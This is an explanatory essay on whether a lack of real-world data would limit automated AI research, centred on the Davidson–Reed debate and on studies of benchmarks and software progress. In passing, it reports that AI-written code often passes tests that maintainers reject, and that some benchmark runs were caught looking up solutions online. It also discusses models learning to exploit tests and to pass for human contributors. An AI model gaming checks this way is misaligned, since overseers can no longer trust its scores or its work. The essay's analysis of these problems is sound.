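# Whether automated AI research is limited by data from real-world activity

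## What the question is and what data AI training uses

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, building and testing new AI systems, with little or no human labour. Many people in the field expect it to speed up AI progress, perhaps enormously, because each generation of systems would help build a better one. But AI training also needs data, and much of the data behind today's AI came from people writing, working or trading for their own reasons. Forecasters disagree about whether AI systems doing research in a data centre could keep improving without new data of this kind.

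The question is how far an AI lab could get if its models did all of its research and it received no new information from outside. The lab would keep its chips, code and existing datasets, but it would have no customers and hire no outside experts. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that AI could become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre and find a way of learning that needs far less data than current methods. He thinks that once it had access to outside data, it could learn most work in competitive industries within about a year. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed expects an isolated lab to keep improving its scores on its own tests without learning how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company. The two sides disagree mostly about time. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence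 race*, a Transformer news article on the dispute, one side expects months and the other five years, twenty or more.

Neither Davidson nor Reed expects a lab as sealed off as this one. Davidson assumes that models will have some real tasks to check their methods against, and Reed's data centre is only "largely separated" from the economy. The extreme case still helps separate the claim that data would limit AI's improvement at AI research from the claim that data would limit AI's spread to other work. A person can hold either claim without the other. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, treats it as conceivable that companies could fully automate their own research and still lack the "last-mile" data, specific to each real-world task, that their systems would need elsewhere. A lab can observe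 its own research continuously, but it can't observe work in a hospital ward or a factory in the same way.

### How companies make a model

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, and companies train it in roughly three stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's numbers slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Because the next token is the answer, nobody has to label the text, and a company can use almost any web page, book or program it can obtain. Forethought estimates that current models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a human ever processes.

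A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Companies therefore train it further on demonstrations. Each demonstration is a request paired with a good answer or, increasingly, a trajectory, which is a step-by-step record of someone carrying out a task. This data is scarcer than pretraining data and costs much more. According to press reports that Forethought cites, OpenAI's Project Mercury paid over 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples.

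Models can write some of the demonstrations themselves. In the notes to AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a common way to give a chatbot its character. The company tells a pretrained model that it is a helpful and honest assistant, collects the conversations it then writes, and trains the model on them with the opening description removed, so that it keeps the character without being given the description. Data that a model or a simulation produces is called synthetic data.

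In the third stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The model now generates its own trajectories, but somebody else must supply the tasks and a way of scoring them. These are usually packaged as an RL environment, which is a simulated workplace, program or problem set. Transformer compares these environments to video games, such as a Pokémon game in which a model could catch creatures, fight and trade, and collect points according to the results. RL can work without human examples when the rules are exact and scoring is automatic. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero system mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

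Most office work and most research are harder to turn into RL environments. Reed cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment to address a single failure observed in a leading model. A model may also take hundreds or thousands of steps before it gets any reward, as Forethought points out, so a long attempt gives it little to learn from. Davidson thinks scoring the intermediate steps could bring a large but one-time increase in usable data.

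AI research also needs data for testing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts gathering datasets for both training and evaluation as part of designing an experiment. A lab needs tasks outside the training set to tell whether a new training method is better, and a sealed lab might run out of trustworthy tests before it runs out of training material. Much of Reed's case depends on this.

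### Automated research and its three inputs

Chan and colleagues divide AI research and development into producing and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Toner and colleagues use a broader definition that also includes collecting data and making better chips. Both groups use "automation" for any degree of AI involvement. In that sense, automation has already begun, since the leading companies give their models part of the work. The dispute about data concerns automation in which people do little or none of the work.

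Davidson describes a milestone on the way to that end, which Forethought calls AI-human parity. A company reaches it when its AIs, without human researchers, could make a year's worth of progress (at the 2020–25 rate) as fast as its human researchers could without any AI developed after 2020. By then, people and AIs working together would do far better than either alone. Davidson's rough estimate assumes that together they supply ten times as much research labour as before, and that research output, which also depends on computing, rises with labour to the power of about 0.5. Software progress would then be about three times as fast (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2). Overall AI progress would only roughly double, because growth in the supply of chips would not have sped up.

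The question is where a software intelligence explosion could start. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from automated research on algorithms and data while the stock of chips grows slowly. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines it similarly, as acceleration without additional hardware. Acceleration here means that each step of improvement takes less time than the step before. Davidson gives an example in which AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If a shortage of data stretched those periods to six months and six weeks, progress would be slower at every level but would still accelerate. So "data would limit AI research" can mean that a shortage of data would delay progress, or that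 it would stop the acceleration altogether. Evidence of delay is often poor evidence that the acceleration would stop.

AI progress has three main inputs: computing, algorithms and data. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* lists all three as things that might constrain it. AI 2027 lists only computing and better algorithms, and attributes about half of current progress to each. Forecasts depend on whether data is counted separately. Researchers usually measure software progress as the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given capability, and a cleaner dataset can reduce the computing needed just as a better training procedure can. Davidson acknowledges that a large fraction of the measured gains may come from better data. If so, anyone who extrapolates "algorithmic progress" into an era of automated research is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that data will keep improving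 too.

Computing also limits how much data a lab can use, because every token takes computing to train on. A lab with a fixed stock of chips therefore cannot keep multiplying its training data by ten. During a software intelligence explosion, the amount of data could hardly grow, so any contribution from data would have to come mainly from better or different material. AI companies still spend less on data than on computing. Transformer reports that their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on computing, though the gap narrows if one counts the staff time and chips they use to make data themselves.

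### Four kinds of real-world data

Real-world data is information that people and machines produce by acting in the world. Much of the disagreement about whether it limits automated AI research arises because writers mean different kinds of data.

The most plentiful kind of training data is writing about a task. Players of the card game Dominion, for example, have posted a lot of strategy advice online. A model that trains on the advice can write persuasive advice too, but Reed observes that this training does not make the model good at winning.

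Another kind of data records a task as it is done, such as a log of every move in a card game or a recording of a banker building a financial model in Excel, cell by cell. Forethought uses the Excel example to show how a dataset can contain many finished spreadsheets and nothing about how anyone built them.

Another kind of data is feedback on how the task turned out, such as whether the player won, whether the volunteers who maintain the software accepted a proposed change, or whether the patient recovered. Without this feedback, a model can copy what people did but cannot distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

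Finally, some information does not exist until someone acts. Nobody has a record of how customers will respond to a product that no one has sold yet, and the customers themselves may not know. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek and gives it a lot of weight. Some facts about nature are similarly unavailable in advance. In Transformer's example, an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

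These kinds match the training stages fairly well. Pretraining mostly uses writing about tasks, demonstrations are records of tasks, and RL needs feedback. No stage can use information that does not exist yet. A simulation may supply a guess at it, and how good such guesses could become is one of the cruxes. Computer code is unusual because the text of a program is the work itself rather than a description of it, and a computer can often check the result within seconds. Reed thinks this is one reason AI has advanced faster in coding than elsewhere.

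The sealed lab therefore starts with a vast stock of writing and a smaller stock of records. Its experiments add new records and feedback every day, but only about AI research, not about other fields such as nursing or contract law.

### Three shortages and three phases

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage, a distinction Davidson credits to the researcher Herbie Bradley. A lab short of quantity needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as more Wikipedia-like text or more coding environments of the same difficulty. A lab short of quality needs better examples of the same skills, such as expert solutions to hard mathematics problems or the same dataset with the poor material filtered out. A lab short of coverage has data that leaves out some skill entirely, as a collection of text and code might leave out how to operate factory machines.

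Davidson also divides the future into three phases. In the first, AI improves much as it has in recent years until it matches people at AI research. In the second, the software intelligence explosion, it rapidly gets better at that research inside a data centre, while its skill at very different kinds of work may grow much more slowly. In the third, broad deployment, it learns thousands of specific jobs from data about them. The claim that data limits AI research is about the first two phases, and the claim that data limits AI's spread is about the third. Each of the three shortages might hold AI back in each phase, which gives nine separate questions.

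| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Will human text and code run short before models match human researchers? | Can experts supply good enough examples of difficult research? | Does data exist on skills such as choosing which experiment to run? |
| Software intelligence explosion | Can progress continue on roughly the same amount of data? | Where do better examples come from once models surpass the best experts? | Can models master techniques so new that nobody has written about them? |
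| Broad deployment | How many examples of each job does a model need? | Are ordinary recordings of work, mistakes included, good enough? | Who will provide data on jobs the lab has never observed? |

The grid has two weak points. Its coverage column combines data that exists but nobody has collected, such as the factory worker's know-how, with data that nobody can collect yet because the events have not happened. The first kind can be bought quickly, but getting the second mostly means paying for the action and waiting. The order of the rows is also open to dispute. Davidson accepts that the phases will blur, and would blur much more without a software intelligence explosion, but the grid still puts deployment last, after superhuman research ability. Reed thinks the data for broad superintelligence has to come from deployment across the economy, so deployment could not wait until the end.

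### How the debate arose

The argument took its present form in about eighteen months. AI 2027 appeared in April 2025. In the accompanying *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) gave a median of about one year from an AI that outperforms the best human coders to superintelligence, with no increase in training compute. The scenario's fictional lab pays people to record themselves doing long tasks, at an estimated cost of $4 billion a year (20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour), but a lack of data never delays the lab for long. Two months later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised doubts. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argued that models do not learn on the job as employees do, and that no large body of data on computer use exists to train them with. Patel thought a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" was possible instead, with copies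 of one AI learning in many jobs at once and pooling what they learned. In May 2026, Reed's essay developed such doubts into a general argument that a closed-off lab would lack the data it needs. Forethought published Tom Davidson's answer to the data objection on 8 September 2026. Davidson concedes that data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, but would be surprised if data shortages made the software intelligence explosion that follows take more than twice as long.

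## The argument that a closed-off AI lab would lack the data it needs

Many forecasters expect broad superintelligence to follow soon after AI systems take over AI research. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, thinks it more than 60% likely that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. Reed does not dispute forecasts of that kind in his essay. He disputes the next step, from AI that can do AI research to AI that can do nearly everything. His argument runs roughly as follows:

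1. Models become good at the things they get to practise.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Better sample efficiency, meaning learning more from less data, does not help, because for most tasks the relevant data does not exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data do not help either. A lab cannot tell whether it is succeeding at a task it does not yet understand, and some data arises only when people in a market act on preferences that no simulator knows.
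5. Broad superintelligence therefore has to wait until companies deploy AI throughout the economy.

The claims about practice and about what companies hold are empirical, and a new training method or dataset could make them false. The claim about sample efficiency is partly arithmetic, because a learner that needs a thousand times less data still can't learn from no data. Whether a closed-off lab would have no data is an empirical question, and the answer differs from task to task. The claims about simulation are also only partly empirical. Nobody can record a customer's choice before the customer makes it, but how well someone could have predicted that choice is an empirical question.

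The premises support only a weaker conclusion, that someone has to act in the world and the lab has to observe what happens. Reed grants in a footnote that a lab could recreate parts of the economy itself, for example by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Whether the lab needs deployment across the whole economy or a few hundred trials depends on how much data a model needs.

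### Practice and the wrong kind of text

Reed cites the unevenness of AI abilities as evidence that skill needs practice. For example, he says models outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while still losing at noughts and crosses. He attributes such gaps mainly to what the training data covered and sees no reason they should close once AI does the research. He also quotes the researcher Zhengdong Wang, who says labs "used to get bundles of capabilities with each scale" and now have to work for each one separately.

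This is evidence about the training methods of 2025 and early 2026. Reed admits that he may underrate how well RL generalises to new tasks, but he argues that if it generalised well, AI companies would have shown this by now, after more than a year of heavy RL training. That argument is fairly weak, since companies have commercial reasons to say little about their training. But Davidson, his main opponent, also finds in a piece for Forethought that generalisation from RL still seems fairly limited. The two disagree about whether a better learning method would change this.

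Reed argues that so much text gives a model so little practice because pretraining rewards predicting the text, which for most tasks differs from doing the task well. A model scores well on online advice about Dominion by predicting what an experienced player would write next, whether or not the advice wins games. Programming is different because predicting the next line of a working program requires determining what the program should do next, which is most of what a programmer does. For most tasks, Reed thinks, training a language model is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. For example, predicting every word of a US president's biography would not give a model the skills to become one.

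Reed asks how good AI companies' models would be at coding if the companies had today's researchers and chips but the Internet had never existed. He guesses that progress would be very painful and would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. Ten billion hours is about five million working years. He claims that AI companies are in that position now for most kinds of task.

The thought experiment separates how hard a task is from how much of it people happened to publish, and coding does look like a task where they happened to publish a lot. But before the Internet existed, people learned to program from a manual and some months at a terminal. The billions of hours are what current training methods would need, so the example mostly illustrates how much data those methods use. Reed would reply that efficiency cannot help where there is no data at all. But the early programmers could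 practise on a computer and see when their programs failed, so his claim strictly applies only to tasks where a lab has no records and nowhere to try things out.

Reed's best example falls slightly short of that. He is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort, though he calls the general claim partly a guess. In a footnote, he doubts that a future model could design a superior drone from start to finish without advice from the front line or data from the crashes of its first prototypes. A few crashes and conversations with soldiers would provide real-world data, but not a large dataset.

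He sees two ways for companies to get more practice data. They can build software interfaces to more of the world, or they can let models act more directly, through ordinary computer programs now and robots later. He argues that both require a company to deploy its models for customers and persuade those customers to share what the models learn.

### Can a lab tell whether its models are improving?

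Reed takes his title from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A lab compares training methods by testing the models they produce. A method can raise the score by improving the skill being tested or by exploiting something the test doesn't check. If the lab has no other way to assess the skill, it can't tell these apart, and the harder it searches for high scores, the more methods of the second kind it will select.

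How much damage this does depends on the test. Suppose a method's score is its true skill plus an error, and the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. If the lab tries many methods and keeps the one with the highest score, then on average half of that method's lead over the average method comes from skill and half from error. The lab would still progress, but only half as fast as it thought. Reed's "Goodhart Singularity", in which an isolated AI only appears to approach superintelligence, would require a test that is much easier to exploit than the task is to get better at.

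Reed's main evidence is that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. The figure comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code. Reed describes the graders as AI, but they are ordinary software tests run on the changed program.

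METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) and had them review 296 AI-written changes as they normally would. The changes came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the 500 problems. METR did not tell the reviewers where a change came from. To see how consistent they were, it also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

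Even after that correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They objected to the code style of some changes, while others broke something else or did not solve the problem. METR also estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time. It was about 50 minutes when the automatic grader judged success and about 8 minutes when maintainers did.

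METR cautions that the models had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. It also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study shows that a test can overstate usefulness by a lot, but not that the models were unable to meet the higher standard.

Reed also writes that one can raise SWE-bench scores without raising merge rates. In METR's results, both rose with newer models, but maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. METR treats even that difference as weak evidence, and it mostly disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to Reed's claim, finding that a flat line predicted METR's merge rates slightly better than a rising one. But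 the data don't include the newer models, and they cover too few models to establish the shape of a trend. On balance, the METR data look more like the milder case, in which real skill rises more slowly than the score.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) later tried to build the maintainers' judgement into a test, described in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They listed the faults that would stop them from accepting a change, and a model that commits any of these scores zero. They also tried to get good scores with bad code, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells coding agents, but these low scores do not make its product look good.

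FrontierCode partly supports Reed's argument and partly weakens it. The maintainers spent at least 6,000 hours on it, or about three working years, which an AI company could easily pay for. So a modest amount of outside judgement can repair a poor test, at least for a while. But models can then expose weaknesses in the new test. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revision that gives zero to runs caught looking up the solution online, and Cognition has since moved on to version 2.0. A sealed lab could keep using an old version but could not ask the maintainers for another. Software is also easier to judge this way than some other work, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing an equivalent list of disqualifying faults for a company's ten-year strategy.

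Reed proposes relying on real users, who he thinks provide the only test that matters. But their judgments are also noisy. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared proposed performance fixes in five software projects, which merged 41% of the AI agents' changes and 80% of people's. Much of that gap reflects who may approve which changes. In the airbyte project, human authors merged 136 of the 145 human changes that nobody else had approved, while only 8 of 97 unapproved agent changes were merged. Across the five projects, the merge rates for changes that a reviewer had approved were almost equal, at 95% and 96%.

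Reviewers' attitudes also affect which changes get merged. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how readily they would accept changes that had already passed the automatic checks. For rewrites that don't change a program's behaviour, 146 reviewers were less willing to accept the AI's version and 21 were more willing. Reviewers can also be lenient. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 73.5% of the AI changes it studied, many of which introduced new code-quality warnings. Deployment gives a lab more to learn from, but Goodhart's law still applies. A lab that trained its models on merge decisions might partly teach them to pass for human contributors.

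Real users do have an advantage over any stored test, because they change. Herbie Bradley, the researcher whose classification of data shortages Davidson uses, suggested to Reed that the mix of tasks in the economy may shift as AI takes some of them over. Old recordings would then describe work that nobody does any more. Code review may be an early example. In the crewAI project, AI agents wrote review comments on 220 of the 283 agent changes, and METR expects that maintainers' standards could change substantially as agents write more of the code.

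### Markets and unknown preferences

Reed's other reason for doubting simulation comes from economics, and he calls it both more fundamental and more speculative than the measurement problem. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that an economy has to make use of knowledge that is scattered among individuals and that no one mind has in full. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. If one mind knew everybody's preferences and all the available means, Hayek wrote, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". Prices let people act on the scattered knowledge without collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, and hardly any of them need to know whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for the metal.

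Reed applies this to training data. People reveal whether a product is good by buying it or not. To simulate their reactions correctly, an AI would already have to know their preferences, so it would learn nothing from the simulation. He concludes that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not produce the practice data for some tasks.

This goes further than Hayek's essay, which is mostly about knowledge that people already have and cannot easily pass on to a planner. A shopkeeper, for example, knows which customers pay late, and an AI company could find that out by asking or watching. Reed's claim is about facts that "don't exist anywhere yet". His argument is strongest for such facts, but they are only part of what an AI would need to know to run a shop.

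Hayek was also arguing against a planner who has to direct a whole economy at once. An AI that runs one business has a much smaller problem. Hayek stressed how little each participant in a market needs to know, because prices convey the rest of the information, and an AI that enters a market sees the same prices as everybody else. So Hayek's argument supports Reed's view that the AI has to enter the market, but gives little support to the idea that it would then need enormous amounts of data. A reader commenting on a Hayekian essay about AI at the Cosmos Institute similarly argues that even if perfect central planning may be impossible, planning could still be ten times better than it is now.

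Reed compares an AI leaving the data centre to his own experience of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and about five minutes into the game his predictions are worthless. He expects a self-improved AI to fare similarly in the real economy. But the other players' plans also fail, and somebody still wins the game. New employees and company founders start out ignorant of their customers too, and many become competent after months of feedback. An AI that learned from experience as quickly as they do could also become competent within months. One reader of Reed's essay extends the argument to an AI that has wiped out humanity, and suggests that its training would be useless in such an unfamiliar world, but that follows only if the AI stops learning when its training ends.

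Reed anticipates this reply and asks how a sealed lab could develop a good method for learning on the job without a diverse set of real problems to try it on. He points out that evolution had such problems when it produced human learning. Davidson answers that a lab could develop the method on many kinds of digital task and check it against a few real ones. The disagreement has now moved from markets to the measurement problem, which Reed has fallen back on. It depends on how small a sample of real tasks could be, and how varied it would need to be, to show that a learning method works.

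Many valuable tasks do not depend on anyone's unknown preferences. Reed gives three examples of tasks that a closed-off data centre would fail at: curing Alzheimer's disease, designing mosquito-sized killer drones and managing a very large company. Only managing the company depends heavily on what customers will choose. A drone has to work within the laws of physics and against an enemy who adapts, and whether an Alzheimer's drug works does not depend on what anybody wants.

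Such work still needs a different kind of contact with the world. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* examined 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six. Most of the others involve physical work such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. A lab could get data on these tasks by working with a few hospitals and research institutes, which is far less than deployment throughout the economy. This is consistent with Reed's broader claim that people have to generate the data, but Hayek's argument does not support that claim here.

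### Broad skills and skill at AI research

The essay's five steps don't show that a shortage of data would slow AI research. Reed explicitly exempts coding, and he notes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer there and in some marketing, communications and legal work. AI research seems to be exempt for the same reason, since a lab is the main user of its own research tools and can see whether its experiments succeed. Reed and Clark could therefore both be right, as AI might build its own successors by 2028 and still manage hospitals poorly for years.

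Reed has since told Transformer that the need for data would also slow the research, which is a stronger claim. He said it takes experience to learn, for example, which experiments are worth running or how to operate a computing cluster the size of a small city. This may be true, but it needs its own evidence, because the examples of the board game, the customers and the missing Internet all concern work outside the lab.

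The measurement problem does connect the two claims. A lab can check for itself whether a new method trains the same model with less computing. But if the aim is a system that can learn law or nursing, the lab has only its tests to judge whether a method makes the system better at those jobs. Reed quotes Wang's description of AI researchers as people who want an important problem and a clear evaluation, and then just want to optimise. Automated researchers with the same habit could do excellent work towards the wrong target, in which case the lab's research would speed up but the results would be worth less than they appeared.

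Bradley objects to the picture of a lab as "a black box separate from the world". Real AI companies have customers, contractors and staff with experience of other jobs. These connections tend to support Davidson's argument, which requires only a small amount of outside data. They support Reed's argument if the amount has to be large, because the pace of AI progress would then follow the pace of the outside business.

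### What Reed concludes for policy

Reed thinks AI policy gives too much attention to secret progress. Policymakers and safety researchers increasingly worry about "internal deployment", in which a company uses its most capable models on its own work and may not release them. According to Reed, in 2024 and 2025 the main concern in companies' safety frameworks shifted from models that could copy themselves and survive independently to models that could automate AI research. If broad capabilities come only through deployment to customers, the important progress would happen where outsiders could see it. He does not think this makes superintelligence impossible, and he doubts the world will look anything like normal in 50 years.

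Reed exempts skills whose work consists of text that a computer can check, and breaking into computer systems is largely such a skill. Forethought lists cybersecurity next to mathematics and software engineering as work where training carries over strongly to AI research. A lab would still be a serious concern if its models secretly became superhuman at these tasks but stayed mediocre at running a business. Reed's argument supports watching deployment more closely, but it justifies watching internal use less only for dangers that require broad skills.

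Reed also expects those who hold records of real economic activity to gain power. He advises them to use that power, as he says Ukraine is already doing. He thinks Europe has little chance of building superintelligence itself but has a valuable stock of industrial and scientific data. How much power these holders would have depends on the same unsettled question of how much data a model needs. If a model could learn hospital administration from a few months of one hospital's records, thousands of hospitals could sell such records and none could charge much. A country with the only detailed records of a drone war is in a much better position.

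Finally, Reed suggests that AI companies may stop waiting for customers' data and enter industries themselves, one at a time, owning each business from end to end. He cites the writer David Oks, who expects fully automated firms to displace more workers than existing firms that adopt AI. Reed says people should start working out the conditions under which they would want this, but does not say whether it would be good or bad.

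## How much past progress came from data, and how much human text is left

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extend the past rate of software progress, which includes any gains that came from data. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing and half from better software, and it counts data as software. Its simulation bases future software progress on the labour of designing better algorithms and the computing used to test them, and does not include a limit on the supply of data.

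If much of the past improvement came from finding, cleaning and buying better human data, the trend may not continue once developers have used the best of it. Davidson, writing for Forethought, calls this limit the human-quality ceiling, which is the quality of the best data a lab could easily get from human experts or from things humans have built. Filtering removes text far below the ceiling, and paying experts for demonstrations brings data close to it. To go higher, a lab would have to create better examples than people have. Davidson thinks this is possible but harder, and he accepts that if it is much harder, forecasts like his own have been too aggressive.

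### How researchers measure software progress

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^20 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and it scores 60% on a test. A year later, another developer gets the same score with 10^20 FLOP. The second model needed a third as much computation, so researchers record software progress of 3× a year. They may also say that the same chips now provide three times as much "effective compute".

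The second developer could have done this by training a new architecture (a new arrangement of the calculations inside the model) on the same text, or by keeping the old architecture and removing spam and duplicate pages from the text. The recorded figure is 3× either way, but the prospects for further progress next year differ. Researchers may think of a better architecture at any time, and it will probably work on other text too. Removing spam and duplicates stops helping once they are gone, and after that the developer needs better text.

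Even the total rate is very uncertain. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected estimates that ranged from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Most of them compare models that companies happened to release at different times, which can be very misleading. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate held for a year, progress would be 5^12×, or roughly 240 million×. Ho's own guess is 10× a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×.

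If software efficiency grew 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs are not very different. He suggests two explanations: better data, and a few algorithms whose advantage grows as developers use more computing power.

On the role of data, Ho relies mainly on the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of the progress credited to algorithms really came from better data. Developers used to train models on barely curated web pages, but now use heavily processed and often synthetic text that targets the skills people test. Alibaba's Qwen3, for instance, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 and performs far better. But Qwen3 also trained on more text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality. A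 proper test would train old and new architectures on both old and new data.

### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new text

An experiment published in September 2026 did this for the years 2019 to 2025. For each year, the experimenters picked one open model recipe (such as the architecture and training settings) and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, which gave a seven-by-seven grid. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which its makers filtered from far larger scrapes of the web. The experimenters scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

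At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and the newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Efficiency gains multiply, so we compare them on a logarithmic scale. A 12-fold gain is about 3.6 doublings and a 3.7-fold gain is about 1.9, so data contributed roughly twice as much as recipes, or about two-thirds of the total. The experimenters instead divide 12 by 3.7 and report that data contributed 3.24 times as much, which overstates the difference. The shares below also use the logarithmic scale, on which they add up to 100%.

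The two gains also seem to overlap. If they were independent, a developer that adopted both would gain about 44×, but the experimenters measured a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. If all these figures share the same baseline, data's share of the joint gain could be from about half to nine-tenths, depending on which change one counts first. The experimenters themselves consider the gains mostly independent, because fixed effects for each recipe and text collection explain 88% of the variation in the grid's scores. But they trained only one model per cell.

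The largest models in the experiment were trained with about a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, which is roughly the present frontier. The experimenters suspect that data quality matters less for large models, because small models have little capacity to waste on poor text. They also think model research has mostly helped by making very large runs possible. Training at that scale tends to become unstable or run out of memory, and an experiment with small models can't show the value of preventing this.

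The Pile, a broad collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than OpenWebText. The experimenters attribute this partly to the benchmarks, which are questions in ordinary English web prose, so some of the measured "quality" is resemblance to the test. The experiment mostly measures better selection from the same web pages, and doesn't cover expert demonstrations or RL environments, on which AI companies now spend heavily.

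### Gains that grow with computing

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives almost the opposite account. It tries to explain an earlier estimate, by Ho and others, that the computing needed for a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Performance here means how well a model predicts text, measured by its loss (lower is better).

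They first took a small modern Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and undid its refinements one at a time. Most of the refinements gave a gain of less than 2×. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. The total gain was 7.9×, although the separate gains multiply to 21.7×.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing. They estimate that it was about 77× at the scale of 2017 training runs and more than 350× at the scale of 2023. A researcher comparing models from those years would count the increase as software progress, even though it required no new invention. They can account for a total gain of 3,360×, 88% of which comes from the switch to Transformers and a change called Chinchilla scaling.

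Chinchilla scaling is a rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text. Developers following an earlier formula had built models that were too large for the text they trained on. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues count this correction as an algorithmic improvement, worth 3.7× at 2023 scale. But developers could get this gain only by training on more text, so at least one algorithmic improvement depended on a growing supply of data.

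These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments stop below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of a large run in 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues keep the curves fixed to their measurements at 10^16 FLOP but vary the gap between the two networks' rates of improvement by a quarter, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. The same two changes still account for most of the progress.

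Some of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues treat as constant may also grow with scale. They credit mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model works on each token, with a 2× gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later work that puts this gain at 7× or 20× in large runs. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, the same piece estimates that efficiency doubled about every seven months from 2017 to 2025, but would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. That slower progress would be due to limited computing power rather than limited data.

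Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They estimate from other studies that better datasets brought a gain of at most 3×, but they leave this out of their total because they consider it too uncertain. Their total falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, and data selection is one of several things they think could explain the gap. Even if data selection explained the whole gap, it would account for less than a fifth of the gain since 2012 on a logarithmic scale.

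### Why the estimates disagree

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they roughly agree about the smaller refinements. The September 2026 experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the switch to the Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues consider the most important change. It also gives each recipe its best balance of model size and text, which removes the Chinchilla gain. Without those two changes, the remaining gains in Gundlach's study come to 2.6×, not far from the 3.7× that the experiment found for newer recipes.

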